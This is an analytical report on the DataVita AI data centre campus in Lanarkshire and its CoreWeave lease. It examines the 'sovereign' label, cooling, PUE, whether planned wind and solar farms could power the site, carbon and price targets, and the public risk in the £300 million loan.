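CoreWeave announced in September 2025 that its UK investment would serve AI labs, businesses, public bodies, research institutions and startups, but it didn't promise any of them a particular share. The UK government said in January that the chips would let "researchers and innovators" power their work. It also didn't say how much they could use or at what price.

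One large customer could take most of the capacity. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI is using the computers in Chester, though it labels this speculative. The National Wealth Fund describes CoreWeave as a supplier to many of the world's leading AI labs, so a similar customer in Lanarkshire is quite plausible. CoreWeave doesn't appear to have named a customer there.

The lease may also displace DataVita's existing customers. Salivio reports that the company is the largest supplier under the Scottish Government's framework for buying cloud and hosting services, and Quinn has said that DataVita supports many critical services in Scotland. DV1 is by far its largest working building. If CoreWeave is taking all 40 MW, these customers would eventually have to move, and DV2's 1 MW would not hold many of them.

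"Full capacity" more likely means the new capacity, which would be 16 MW at DV1. UKTN's description of the work as new capacity for CoreWeave fits this reading better. But the official announcements don't make the distinction, so the amount CoreWeave has contracted is uncertain by up to 24 MW.

The Scottish team that Dell is moving to the zone will work from Mercury House, in the AI Innovation Park, and Dell is not a second tenant of the data centres.

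### Is it "sovereign" with an American tenant?

The National Wealth Fund said the financing would strengthen "the UK's sovereign AI capability". The Scottish National Investment Bank used similar language, and neither defined "sovereign", but the fund also called the project its first support for "domestic compute capacity". Quinn said the UK needs AI capability "built here and run here". In this sense, computing is sovereign if the machines are in the UK and people in the UK operate them.

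This has advantages, because the equipment is subject to UK law and UK customers can keep their data in the country. The word also fits DataVita's existing work for public bodies fairly well, because a Scottish company owns the data centre and provides the cloud service.

The claim is weaker for the capacity that CoreWeave is leasing. A Scottish company will own the building, but CoreWeave, which is American, will own the chips and choose the customers. Nvidia, which designs the chips, is also American. If the UK suddenly needed more computing power for the NHS or for defence, the government could not use CoreWeave's machines just because they are in Lanarkshire. It would need a contract with CoreWeave or legal powers to require access.

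The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities use warrants and similar orders to obtain data that American cloud companies control, even when the data is stored abroad. The Act would probably apply to customer data that CoreWeave controls at Chapelhall.

An American-run data centre in Scotland wouldn't necessarily give the UK control of the computers, which is what many people would take "sovereign" to mean. Defenders of the project could still make a good argument for domestic computing, which is that very few countries could build an AI data centre without American companies, and that an American-run one in Scotland is more useful to the UK than one in Virginia.

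There is no settled test for what counts as "sovereign". The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026) describes a report on the UK's sovereign AI industry in which only three of the ten best-funded companies clearly qualified. CoreWeave's use of the word is also ambiguous. After describing the Scottish project in 2025, it said it was planning "an additional sovereign AI infrastructure deployment", which could mean that both projects were sovereign or only the additional one.

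A public commitment to reserve some of the computing for UK users would strengthen the claim. The Treasury's Data Centre Covenant includes a test on access for the NHS and other public services, but DataVita and CoreWeave don't appear to have said how they would meet it.

### Cooling and water

DataVita plans to use closed-loop cooling, in which liquid circulates through sealed pipes, picks up heat from the equipment and releases it outside through coolers. In the most powerful racks, the liquid can run through metal plates attached directly to the chips. Many other data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which has to be replaced.

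The cooling system recirculates the same liquid, so it needs water mainly for the first fill and occasional top-ups. Its fans and refrigeration equipment may use more electricity than evaporative cooling would. Scotland's cool weather reduces any extra electricity use because outside air can provide more of the cooling.

At launch, DataVita promised "near-zero" water consumption, Scottish Construction Now reported. The DV4 application sets a target of no more than 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour. If DV4's computers drew 120 MW all year, they would use about 1.05 billion kilowatt-hours, and the target would allow about 53 million litres of water, or roughly 144,000 litres a day. Actual use could be far lower, since 0.05 litres is an upper limit and the building wouldn't run at full load all the time.

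### What a PUE of 1.15 means

PUE is all the energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computers use, so a perfect score would be 1. If the computers use 100 MWh and the whole building uses 115 MWh, the PUE is 1.15. Most of the other 15 MWh goes on cooling, with some lost in electrical equipment and a little used for lighting.

DataVita promised a PUE of 1.15 for the campus and gives the same figure for DV1, though Gardiner & Theobald give 1.18 for DV1. DataVita has set a less demanding target for DV4, of below 1.25. The table shows what each figure would mean for a building whose computers draw 120 MW.

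| PUE | Where the figure comes from | Power for the whole building |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | DataVita's launch promise for the campus | 138 MW |
| 1.18 | Gardiner & Theobald's figure for DV1 | 142 MW |
| 1.25 | Upper limit of the target for DV4 | 150 MW |
| 1.3 | Limit for new buildings in the Data Centre Covenant | 156 MW |

The gap between DataVita's launch promise and its limit for DV4 is 12 MW, half of DV1's capacity before the expansion. DataVita may have chosen a cautious figure for the planning application and may still achieve 1.15 at DV4. Either figure would satisfy the Covenant.

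If the reported 120 MW is instead the power for the whole building, a PUE of 1.25 would leave 96 MW for computers. The same uncertainty affects the 500 MW target. With a PUE of 1.15, 500 MW of computers would need a supply of 575 MW.

PUE is also a limited measure of environmental impact. It does not reflect where the electricity comes from or how much useful computing the chips do with it, and a very large data centre with an excellent PUE still uses a great deal of power.

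### Backup generators

Even a brief power cut can shut down a data centre's computers, so backup batteries take over immediately and run until generators start. DV1 has twice the backup power equipment it needs, according to Data Center Map's *DataVita DV1*, so it could lose one complete set and keep running.

DataVita says the site has had no grid power cut in more than ten years, and that DV1's generators have run for a total of one hour outside routine tests. The company plans to run DV4's generators on hydrotreated vegetable oil (HVO), a renewable substitute for diesel, and to fit emissions controls. The generators would need a permit from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency.

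Burning HVO still produces exhaust fumes, which matters because there are homes nearby. DataVita's air quality assessment therefore included an extreme case in which every generator at DV1, DV3 and DV4 ran continuously for 72 hours. DataVita says nothing like this has ever happened at Chapelhall. Routine tests would produce fumes and noise much more often, and there would be more generators to test as the campus grew.

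### Heating University Hospital Monklands

DataVita hopes to send some of the campus's waste heat to University Hospital Monklands, in nearby Airdrie. A heat exchanger would transfer heat from the cooling loop to a separate water pipe running to the hospital. Data centres usually give off heat at too low a temperature for a conventional heating system, so the hospital would probably also need heat pumps to raise it.

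In January 2026, the UK Government said only that plans for using the surplus heat would be "explored" once the site was fully operational. By September, DataVita had included heat recovery in the design of DV4 and was in talks about supplying the hospital that will replace the current Monklands building and the neighbouring BioCity campus. It was also studying whether the heat could warm a community greenhouse, which residents had suggested during the consultation.

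There appears to be no agreement yet to build the pipe or buy the heat. The timing could also be difficult, because DV4 has no planning permission and the new hospital's designers will need to know whether they can rely on it for heating. The scheme would probably use only a small part of the waste heat, because DV4 would give off around 120 MW at full load, far more than a single hospital needs.

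## How the site is to be powered

### The plan for wind, solar and batteries

DataVita plans to run the campus on its own renewable power. The Herald's *Secret talks ahead of planned Lanarkshire AI data centre* quotes the company's website, where DataVita promises dedicated "energy parks" with 800 MW of wind turbines, more than 400 MW of solar panels and 2,400 MWh of batteries. Private wires would carry the electricity to the data centres. DataVita calls the system "grid positive", by which it means exporting surplus clean power to the grid "rather than drawing from it".

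The January statement that Scottish Financial Review quoted included a target of less than 5 grams of greenhouse gas emissions per kilowatt-hour, as well as the 10p ceiling on the cost of power.

DataVita's wind farms would need about 114 turbines of the size planned for Bodinglee, a wind farm that OnPath Energy wants to build in South Lanarkshire. Bodinglee would have 35 turbines and a capacity of up to 245 MW, or 7 MW per turbine. It might also have batteries that could supply 106 MW for four hours, or 424 MWh. DataVita's batteries would store more than five times as much.

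In January the UK Government said DataVita planned to have more than 500 MW of on-site generation within four years, so by early 2030. That is less than half of the 1,200 MW of wind and solar listed on DataVita's website, and the government gave no date for the rest.

### How much electricity it would produce

Wind and solar farms rarely run at full power, so 1,200 MW of generators will not necessarily be enough to supply the 500 MW campus. A farm's capacity factor is the energy it produces in a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. For example, a 100 MW wind farm would produce 876,000 MWh if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year. If it produces 262,800 MWh, its capacity factor is 30 per cent.

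For Scotland, a capacity factor of 30 per cent is a reasonable round figure for new onshore wind, and 10 per cent for solar. Existing Scottish wind farms mostly average somewhat less than 30 per cent, partly because many have older, shorter turbines and partly because NESO often pays them to reduce their output. Solar panels produce nothing at night and very little in a Scottish winter.

| Source | Capacity | Capacity factor | Average output | Energy in a year |
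|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 800 MW | 30 per cent | 240 MW | 2.10 million MWh |
| Solar | 400 MW | 10 per cent | 40 MW | 0.35 million MWh |
| Total | 1,200 MW | | 280 MW | 2.45 million MWh |

Prolific North says the planned generation would be roughly enough for 800,000 Scottish homes. That agrees with the estimate of 2.45 million MWh a year, which works out at about 3.1 MWh per home, close to what a typical household uses.

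A campus with a constant load of 500 MW would use 4.38 million MWh a year. The wind and solar farms would supply 56 per cent of its electricity, and the other 1.93 million MWh would have to come from elsewhere.

The shortfall is larger if the 500 MW covers only the computers. DSIT's statement to the UK Parliament supports that reading, because it describes on-site renewables powering "up to 500MW of compute". At DataVita's promised PUE of 1.15, the campus would then draw 575 MW and use 5.04 million MWh a year, of which the generators would cover 49 per cent.

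Over a year, the planned generation would match the site's consumption at an average load of 280 MW. At a PUE of 1.15, that is enough for about 243 MW of computers, a little under half the campus.

### How far the assumptions matter

The generators would supply a larger share of the campus's yearly electricity if the turbines were better, the hills were windier or the computers were often idle. The table shows this share for different capacity factors. The last column assumes a PUE of 1.15 and 500 MW of computers running at an average of 76 per cent of full load, the level that would explain DSIT's estimate of the electricity discount.

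| Capacity factors | Average output | Constant 500 MW | Constant 575 MW | 76 per cent load (437 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind 25 per cent, solar 10 | 240 MW | 48 per cent | 42 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Wind 30 per cent, solar 10 | 280 MW | 56 per cent | 49 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Wind 35 per cent, solar 11 | 324 MW | 65 per cent | 56 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Wind 40 per cent, solar 12 | 368 MW | 74 per cent | 64 per cent | 84 per cent |

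None of these combinations reaches 100 per cent, not even the very optimistic bottom row. To match a constant 500 MW, the turbines would need a capacity factor of more than 57 per cent, far above what onshore wind farms in Britain achieve. At a capacity factor of 30 per cent, DataVita would need about 1,530 MW of wind, nearly twice what it plans. More solar would help little, because each extra 100 MW of panels adds only about 10 MW to average output.

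Whether DataVita's planned wind and solar farms could match the campus's annual electricity use depends most on how many data centres it builds. DV1, DV3 and DV4 would have roughly 186 MW of computers between them and, even with a PUE of 1.25, would need about 233 MW at full load. If DataVita stopped after DV4 but built all the planned wind and solar farms, the farms would produce more electricity in a year than the campus used.

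In the first stage, the 500 MW of generation promised for early 2030 would average 150 MW if it were all wind, about twice what DV1 and DV3 are likely to need. The early campus could therefore turn out to be "grid positive", as long as DataVita builds the generators, but the 500 MW campus that DataVita and ministers announced would not be.

### Why the batteries don't close the gap

A yearly total also doesn't show when the electricity is generated. A campus could produce as much as it uses over a year and still run short on hundreds of days, because computers need power even when the wind isn't blowing. The batteries are meant to help cover these shortfalls.

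When fully charged, 2,400 MWh of batteries could supply a 500 MW load for 4.8 hours, or a 575 MW load for 4.2 hours, if they can discharge that fast. DataVita doesn't appear to have published the batteries' maximum output in megawatts.

Without wind or sun, the batteries could supply 500 MW for 4.8 hours. That would be long enough for a winter evening, but calm weather in a British winter can last for days. Three days at 500 MW would take 36,000 MWh, fifteen times what the batteries hold. If a light wind kept the turbines at a tenth of their capacity after dark, the batteries would still last only 5.7 hours.

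Batteries only store electricity for later use, and they lose some of it in the process, often 10 to 15 per cent. On a windy night, with the turbines at full power and the campus using 500 MW, the remaining 300 MW would fill the batteries in about eight hours. After that, DataVita would have to export the surplus or turn the turbines down.

The promise to be "grid positive" already implied a grid connection in January, because the site could not export power without one. CMS described the plan that way at the time, as a grid connection combined with private wires, with excess power going to the grid. DataVita's phrase "rather than drawing from it" is inaccurate, because a 500 MW campus would export at some times, import at others and, over the year, import much more than it exported.

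The exports would also be less useful to the rest of the country than they seem, because most would come on windy days, when Scotland often already has surplus electricity.

### The analysis by Action to Protect Rural Scotland

Action to Protect Rural Scotland (APRS), a countryside charity, reached much the same result. It is campaigning for a moratorium on hyperscale data centres, so it has an interest in finding fault with the plan. According to its summary, the energy infrastructure would need 100 square kilometres and would still deliver only half of what the data centres require.

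The summary doesn't give the capacity factors behind the figure of "half", but the calculation above gives similar results, 49 per cent for 500 MW of computers and 56 per cent for a 500 MW campus. APRS would have needed quite unusual assumptions to reach a very different figure.

The area is harder to check, because wind farm boundaries vary a lot. Two comparisons are possible:

- Whitelee, near Glasgow, is the UK's largest onshore wind farm. Prolific North says it covers an area half the size of Bristol, which is about 55 square kilometres, and that DataVita's 800 MW would be more than one and a half times its size. At the same density, DataVita would need over 80 square kilometres for the turbines.
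- Ravengill Energy Park is a scheme by another developer in South Lanarkshire. Its statutory notice on the Public Notice Portal gives about 197 MW on 2,555 hectares. At that density, 800 MW would take up 104 square kilometres. The true figure could be higher, since the 197 MW appears to include batteries.

Solar panels might add about another 8 square kilometres, so APRS's estimate of 100 square kilometres is fair. The foundations and tracks of a wind farm take up only a small part of its land, and farmers can usually keep grazing animals on the rest.

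The site's 9,000 acres (about 36 square kilometres) would have room for perhaps 280 to 350 MW of wind at the density of Whitelee or Ravengill, with no space left for solar panels or data centres. Most of the 800 MW would have to be built elsewhere, so calling it "on-site" would be only partly accurate. A developer might find space around Bodinglee and Ravengill, but both are tens of kilometres south of Chapelhall, and a private wire of that length would be expensive and need the consent of many landowners.

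HFD Group has not responded directly to the 100-square-kilometre figure. A spokesperson told The Herald that the energy parks mean the development "generates its own renewable power", and that it would export surplus energy "rather than competing with households for it". The spokesperson was repeating the claim that APRS disputes, and gave no figures for yearly output or demand. HFD or DataVita could settle much of the argument by publishing the expected output of each energy park and the expected load of each building.

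### How the official description changed

Ministers described the power supply quite differently in August than they had in January.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Description of the power supply |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | UK Government, press release | The energy "will be drawn from on-site renewables" |
| 29 January | DSIT, statement to MPs | The site will be "drawing on on-site renewable energy" |
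| February | John Swinney, Scotland's First Minister, in a letter to Danny Quinn | "Power provision remains a key issue" |
| July | UK Government, to the Guardian | The site will connect to the grid, with its needs met "overwhelmingly" by renewables |
| 18 August | UK Government, press release | "Overwhelmingly by renewables thanks to Scotland's low-carbon energy mix" |

Within about a month of the designation, Scotland's First Minister, Swinney, wrote to Quinn that his government would work with the UK government to secure "timely grid connections" so that the development could go ahead quickly. The Guardian's investigation, which Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'* summarises, revealed the letter.

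According to Prolific North, the Guardian concluded that the project had misrepresented its plans and had virtually no chance of being powered entirely by on-site renewables by 2030. The Guardian also found that the government and the developers had privately acknowledged an "issue" with "power provision". An engineering consultant who has advised several AI Growth Zone projects told the paper that the figures behind many schemes were "at best indicative". The consultant was describing the programme in general, so the remark is weak evidence about Lanarkshire.

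The government's January press release was at least misleading, because a reader would not have guessed from "will be drawn from on-site renewables" that the first AI chips would almost certainly use electricity from the grid. The same release said the site was within "striking distance" of land "ripe for development" for wind and solar, so the energy parks did not exist yet. DV1 was already running on grid power, and DataVita was about to build DV3 next to it.

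The August version is easier to defend because it commits DataVita to much less. In January, "renewables" meant new wind and solar farms that DataVita would build for the campus. By August, it included every wind farm and hydroelectric station that already supplied Scotland, so DataVita could meet the description without building any turbines. The same description would fit the electricity used by any factory or supermarket in Scotland.

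DataVita still plans to build the energy parks. It told the Guardian that its strategy combined new renewable generation and private wires with "intelligent connection to Scotland's electricity system". It didn't explain "intelligent", which might mean using the batteries to avoid drawing power when the grid is under strain.

### The connection and the missing applications

DataVita has some kind of grid connection, because DV1 has been operating for a decade. With 24 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.15, DV1 would need about 28 MW. The expanded DV1 would need 46 MW, and DV3 might bring the total to around 76 MW. Lenders would be unlikely to provide about £300 million for two buildings without evidence that both could get electricity, so DataVita has probably secured enough power for them.

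There is no comparable evidence for the rest of the campus. DataVita and the UK Government don't appear to have published the size of the site's connection, the date of any increase or the name of the substation. In August, the UK Government mentioned Lanarkshire's "abundant energy supply" and its "strategic position within Scotland's electricity network", but these advantages of the area don't show that the site has a contract for power. Any proof of power that DataVita gave in its zone application is in the document that the Scottish Government withheld.

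Apatura has been much more specific about the power supply for Ravenscraig, its rival scheme a few kilometres away. Scottish Financial Review's *£3.9bn giant green AI data centre plan for Ravenscraig* (2025) reported that 550 MW of grid connections were due there by 2030. Apatura's agreements were mostly for battery storage, but it could cite connections for a site the size of DataVita's.

The government accepts that the connection system is "vastly oversubscribed" (Baker McKenzie, *UK Government policy paper delivering AI Growth Zones*, 2026). If DataVita had to join the queue now and wait the eight to ten years that other new developments face, the campus would be connected between 2034 and 2036. Its priority as an AI Growth Zone could shorten the wait once the rules are in place.

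The energy parks are at an even earlier stage. As of early December 2026, neither DataVita nor HFD appears to have announced a planning application for a wind or solar farm to supply the campus. The application that Scottish Construction Now reported in September was only for DV4. The notices that DataVita lodged on 19 January were an early formal step before planning applications, and APRS links the two sites they cover to data centre buildings.

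Plans for batteries are less clear. STV News' *Campaigners reveal concerns over data centre ‘greengrab’ of land* reports that APRS found proposals for battery storage near Chapelhall, some of them not yet at the application stage. Battery developers are active across central Scotland, so a scheme near the site could be unrelated to DataVita. APRS director Kat Jones expects many separate applications connected with the zone, and has asked the council and both governments to make public what the applications would add up to.

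Onshore wind and solar farms of more than 50 MW in Scotland need consent from Scottish ministers under section 36 of the Electricity Act 1989. Ravengill's developer is going through this process now. An applicant normally has to survey birds, peat and noise, often for a year or more, and then wait for a decision. It then has to arrange financing, order turbines and build the wind farm. DataVita would have to do all this in little more than three years to have 500 MW of generation running by early 2030. That would be fast for one large wind farm, and DataVita would probably need several.

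HFD also holds options on land in South Lanarkshire, where a "future phase" could include more energy parks. The company told The Herald that it had no active work, planned application or timetable there, so that land can't help power the site by 2030.

### Could the electricity emit less than 5 grams per kilowatt-hour?

DataVita gives its carbon target in grams of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. It says 5 grams is 97 per cent below the average for London's grid, which implies a London average of about 167 grams.

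Wind and solar farms emit almost nothing while running, but making the turbines and panels does cause emissions. Estimates that include manufacturing are usually around 10 grams per kilowatt-hour or more for onshore wind, and higher for solar. DataVita's figure must therefore cover only the generators' operation, which is a common way to report emissions.

Even on that basis, a figure of 5 grams per kilowatt-hour would allow gas to supply only 1.25 per cent of the campus's electricity, because a modern gas power station emits roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. At a constant load, that is about 110 hours of supply a year.

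With a grid connection, the result depends mostly on the electricity DataVita imports. A 500 MW campus would need to draw at least 44 per cent of its power from the grid. If the rest came from private wires with no emissions, the imported electricity could emit no more than about 11 grams per kilowatt-hour on average.

Another developer's estimate shows how demanding that is. Foxglove found that the company behind a 212 MW data centre at South Gyle in Edinburgh expected it to emit 220,436 tonnes a year, about as much as Edinburgh airport. At full load all year, that would be about 118 grams per kilowatt-hour. The carbon intensity of its electricity may differ, because the estimate may include other emissions and the capacity may exclude cooling. But if DataVita's imports had the same carbon intensity, the campus as a whole would average 52 grams, ten times its target, and emit about 227,000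 tonnes a year instead of 22,000.

DataVita could still get close to 5 grams with a different method of counting. There are at least three to choose from:

- **The Scottish mix.** Scotland gets most of its electricity from wind, nuclear and hydroelectric power, so an average for Scotland alone is much lower than one for Great Britain. If imports averaged 30 grams, the campus would average about 13.
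- **Certificates.** A company can buy certificates from renewable generators that match its yearly use, then report emissions close to zero. The wind farm selling the certificates may have produced its power in a different month from the one in which the data centre used it.
- **The effect of the extra demand.** This method looks at which power stations run harder because the data centre exists. On a windy night that might be a Scottish wind farm that would otherwise have been turned down, and the extra emissions would be close to zero. On a calm January evening it would probably be a gas power station.

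The third method comes closest to measuring the campus's effect on the climate, but it is the hardest to calculate. New wind farms matter under this method because a data centre that relies on existing ones may leave other customers with more gas power. APRS says the Scottish Government's analysis of how "green data centres" affect its climate targets left out emissions from hyperscale data centres.

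### Could it cost less than 10p?

New wind and solar farms can produce electricity for less than 10p per kilowatt-hour (£100 per MWh). In the government's scheme of fixed-price contracts for renewable power, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall won contracts at £50.90 per MWh for Clashindarroch II, a 77 MW wind farm in Aberdeenshire, and £50.07 for a solar farm. These prices are in 2012 money, so the wind price is worth roughly £75 today, or 7.5p per kilowatt-hour.

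That would leave DataVita 2.5p for the private wires, the batteries and any profit for the owners of the energy parks. The margin would be small but plausible, since private-wire power avoids many grid charges. The 10p promise is believable for the hours when the energy parks are producing enough power.

Importing electricity from the grid would raise the campus's average power cost. The Scottish Greens' estimate of a 500 MW data centre's annual bill works out at more than 20p per kilowatt-hour. If the campus got 56 per cent of its electricity from its own generators at 7.5p and the rest from the grid at 20p, the average would be 13p. The proposed discount for AI Growth Zones, worth up to 2.4p on grid power, could reduce that to about 11.9p.

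To stay below 10p, DataVita would need to buy grid power for about 13p or less, before paying for any cables or batteries. It might manage that with a good long-term contract, since a customer of this size has more bargaining power than most. It could also earn money from exports, although prices tend to be low on the windy days when it would have most to sell. Without the energy parks, DataVita would depend entirely on the grid price it could negotiate.

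CoreWeave may be more exposed to the price of power than DataVita. In many data centre leases, the tenant pays for electricity at cost, on top of the rent. The two companies haven't published their terms, so it isn't clear who would pay if power cost more than 10p.

### The effect on other electricity users

The campus would have little effect on the grid if it ran entirely on its own supply, but if it depends on imports, it will need the most grid power in calm weather, including on calm winter evenings, when households need it too. HFD's promise not to compete with households is weakest at those times.

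If DataVita charged the batteries overnight and used them from late afternoon, they could power a 500 MW campus without the grid for more than four hours, long enough to cover most of the evening peak. In a week with little wind, they would have to recharge from the grid, which would increase demand at off-peak times. DataVita has not committed to running the batteries this way and might sometimes make more money by using them differently. A connection agreement could require it to cut its imports from the grid at peak times.

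The other pressure comes from the number of data centres seeking power at once. In November 2025, Foxglove estimated that the sites it had found in the Scottish planning system would need 2,000 to 3,000 MW. APRS now counts more than 6,000 MW, or around 11,000 MW including schemes that haven't reached the planning system. Scotland's peak demand is about 4,000 MW. According to CMS, the motion for a freeze that the Scottish National Party passed in the summer put the planned data centres' combined demand at more than one and a half times that peak, which is similar to APRS's lower figure.

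Many of these projects will never be built, and some developers are probably competing for the same tenants. But the grid company has to plan for a project before anyone knows whether it will go ahead, and new lines and substations take years to build. DataVita's full campus would account for about 8 per cent of the 6,000 MW. If it gets priority for 500 MW or more, some of the housing developments, hospitals and factories in the same queue could wait longer for their connections.

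## Who is paying, and who carries the risk

### What the £8.2 billion covers

DataVita has not published a budget for the £8.2 billion, and ministers repeated the total without saying how many years the spending would take. The UK Government counted the community fund separately. It expected construction workers to build data centres, "supportive infrastructure" and a renewables park. DataVita's plan also includes innovation parks.

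A rough costing shows what the total could include. DV4's budget works out at about £7.1 million per MW, so 500 MW of data centres would cost around £3.5 billion. Assuming reasonable round figures of £1.4 million per MW of wind, £0.6 million per MW of solar and £250,000 per MWh of batteries, DataVita's plans for the energy parks would cost about £2 billion. Together, the data centres and energy parks would cost £5.5 billion, leaving £2.7 billion of the total for private wires, grid equipment, the innovation parks and computer chips.

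The chips for a 500 MW campus would cost more than £2.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of CoreWeave's data centre in Virginia at about $38 million per MW, including chips. At that rate, a fully equipped 500 MW campus would cost $19 billion, or roughly £14 billion. The £8.2 billion therefore probably covers the buildings, the energy parks and only the first chips. If so, tenants would have to spend billions more to equip the whole campus.

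### CoreWeave's £1.5 billion and £2.5 billion

CoreWeave's £2.5 billion is the sum of two pledges for the whole UK. The £1 billion it committed in May 2024 paid for its first two British data centres, both in the south of England. It added £1.5 billion in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. At most 60 per cent of the total is therefore for Scotland.

CoreWeave's £1.5 billion may not all be going to Lanarkshire. The company announced it for data centre capacity and operations across the United Kingdom, and described its work with DataVita as "part of this investment". But Greenberg's *US AI Firm Invests £1.5BN in Scottish Data Centre* placed the whole sum at DataVita's Lanarkshire campus, and by January CoreWeave's international managing director, Ben Richardson, was calling it "this £1.5 billion investment with DataVita".

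STV News' *Lanarkshire will be one of the most advanced AI sites* (2026) quotes a statement that attributed the £1.5 billion to DataVita and CoreWeave jointly. If that is right, the figure already includes DataVita's spending on the buildings, and adding DataVita's loans to it would count the same money twice.

CoreWeave also made the pledge four months before the government designated the zone, so the designation itself can't have prompted the pledge, though the companies may already have been hoping for zone status.

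### How much has been raised

The table counts CoreWeave's £1.5 billion as separate from DataVita's spending and as entirely for Lanarkshire, which is the most generous reading.

| Part of the project | Amount | Share of £8.2 billion | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV1 expansion and DV3 | About £300 million of loans | 4 per cent | Financed, with a tenant under contract |
| DV4 | £849.6 million | 10 per cent | Planned, with no tenant or lender announced |
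| CoreWeave's investment | Up to £1.5 billion | Up to 18 per cent | Announced; CoreWeave has signed a lease but published no spending plan |
| Everything else | At least £5.55 billion | At least 68 per cent | Announced only |

The loans and the DV4 budget together come to £1.15 billion, or 14 per cent of the total. Only the loans are committed money, and their total is the most DataVita can borrow, which may be more than it has borrowed so far. DataVita and its parent, HFD Group, are probably putting in some of their own money, but they haven't said how much.

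Developers usually raise money one building at a time, once they have permission and a tenant, so a low figure after ten months doesn't mean the project is failing. But it does mean that most of the £8.2 billion was not yet "committed" in January, when the government said it was.

### The August loan, step by step

DataVita is borrowing about £300 million from five lenders. The National Wealth Fund's guarantee protects only some of them.

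Three commercial banks, ING, ABN AMRO and Santander, are lending DataVita £252.5 million. ING advised on the deal and coordinated it, and Santander, as agent, handles payments and paperwork for the group. The National Wealth Fund guarantees 80 per cent of this lending (£202 million) but lends nothing itself. If DataVita repays the banks in full, the fund pays nothing. Guarantors normally charge a fee, but the fund has not published one.

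The Scottish National Investment Bank is lending £35 million without a guarantee. Siemens Financial Services is also lending without one, through Siemens Bank. Neither lender has stated the Siemens amount, but subtracting the other loans from £300 million leaves about £12.5 million.

The official announcements present the guarantee as a way of bringing in private lenders. Those lenders do provide most of the cash, but public bodies carry most of the risk. The National Wealth Fund, owned by the UK government, and the Scottish National Investment Bank, owned by Scottish ministers, together have £237 million at stake, or 79 per cent of the total. The private lenders have about £63 million at stake, made up of the banks' unguaranteed £50.5 million and the Siemens loan.

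### Why a 15-year lease lets DataVita borrow

An empty data centre earns nothing, so a bank lending to build one has to guess whether anybody will rent it. CoreWeave's 15-year lease of DV1 and DV3 largely removes that uncertainty. DataVita can show lenders the lease, and they can work out how large a loan the rent would repay.

The rent, interest rate and length of the loan are not public. If DataVita repaid £300 million in equal yearly payments over 15 years at 7 per cent interest, each payment would be about £33 million. Lenders normally want the borrower's income after running costs to be comfortably higher than the payments. If they wanted it to be 30 per cent higher, the two buildings would need to bring in about £43 million a year after running costs.

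The lease also makes repayment of the loan depend on a single company, CoreWeave. A data centre with a hundred small customers can lose several and still pay its lenders, but DV1 and DV3 would lose most or all of their income at once if CoreWeave stopped paying. In the example above, DataVita would still owe £231 million after five years. It would then have to find another tenant, pay from its other business or default.

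The lenders' protection depends partly on which CoreWeave company signed the lease. Large groups often sign leases through a local subsidiary. If CoreWeave did this and its American parent didn't guarantee the rent, DataVita might have a claim only on a British company with few assets. DataVita and CoreWeave haven't said how they arranged this.

### What a default would cost

In a default, the lenders would try to recover their money by selling the buildings or finding a new tenant. The example here assumes that they eventually get back 60p of every pound.

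The National Wealth Fund has not published the rules for sharing losses, so the calculation assumes that DataVita has drawn the full £300 million and repaid none of it, that all five lenders have an equal claim on the proceeds from selling the buildings, and that the fund bears 80 per cent of the three banks' final loss.

If the lenders recover 60 per cent of their loans, they lose £120 million in total. The three banks' share is £101 million, of which the fund covers £80.8 million and the banks bear £20.2 million, or about £6.7 million each if they lent equal amounts. The Scottish National Investment Bank loses £14 million and Siemens about £5 million. Taxpayers lose £94.8 million through the fund and the Scottish National Investment Bank.

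| Who bears the loss | Most they could lose | 80 per cent recovery | 60 per cent recovery | 40 per cent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Wealth Fund | £202m | £40.4m | £80.8m | £121.2m |
| ING, ABN AMRO and Santander together | £50.5m | £10.1m | £20.2m | £30.3m |
| Scottish National Investment Bank | £35m | £7m | £14m | £21m |
| Siemens (estimated) | £12.5m | £2.5m | £5m | £7.5m |
| All | £300m | £60m | £120m | £180m |

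The split would be different if the fund had agreed to absorb the banks' losses first, up to £202 million. At a 60 per cent recovery, the fund would then bear the whole £101 million loss. The announcements describe the guarantee only as "equating to 80%" of the banks' lending, which fits equal sharing better but doesn't rule out this arrangement.

The fund might also have to pay the banks £202 million soon after the default, before anyone knew the final loss, and then wait years for its £121.2 million share of the recovery.

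A recovery of 60 per cent is only an illustration. DV1 and DV3 have power and cooling, which are valuable when data centres are scarce, and another AI company might take them over quickly. But CoreWeave would be most likely to fail in a slump in demand for AI computing, when its competitors would be giving up space too. CoreWeave owns the chips inside and has its own lenders, so the chips would probably not help DataVita's lenders.

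### CoreWeave's finances

CoreWeave's sales are growing very quickly, but it is losing money and has a lot of debt. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) gives the figures for the third quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) gives those for the second.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
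| Interest | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Customer contracts still to be fulfilled, at the end of the quarter | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its interest for the quarter was about four times its operating income, the profit before interest and tax, which was $207 million. It expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and other long-term assets this year, nearly three times its expected revenue. It can only do that with money from lenders, shareholders or customers who pay in advance.

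The main credit rating agencies all rate CoreWeave below investment grade, the level at which they consider a borrower fairly safe. Moody's gave it Ba3 and Fitch BB- in May 2025, both three steps below investment grade, according to *CoreWeave gets Ba3 CFR from Moody’s, $1.5bn senior unsecured notes rated B1* (2025) and *Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included* (2025). S&P rates it one step lower, at B+, and kept that rating in 2026 but changed the outlook to positive, according to AllMind AI's *CoreWeave outlook revised to positive by S&P, B+ rating affirmed*.

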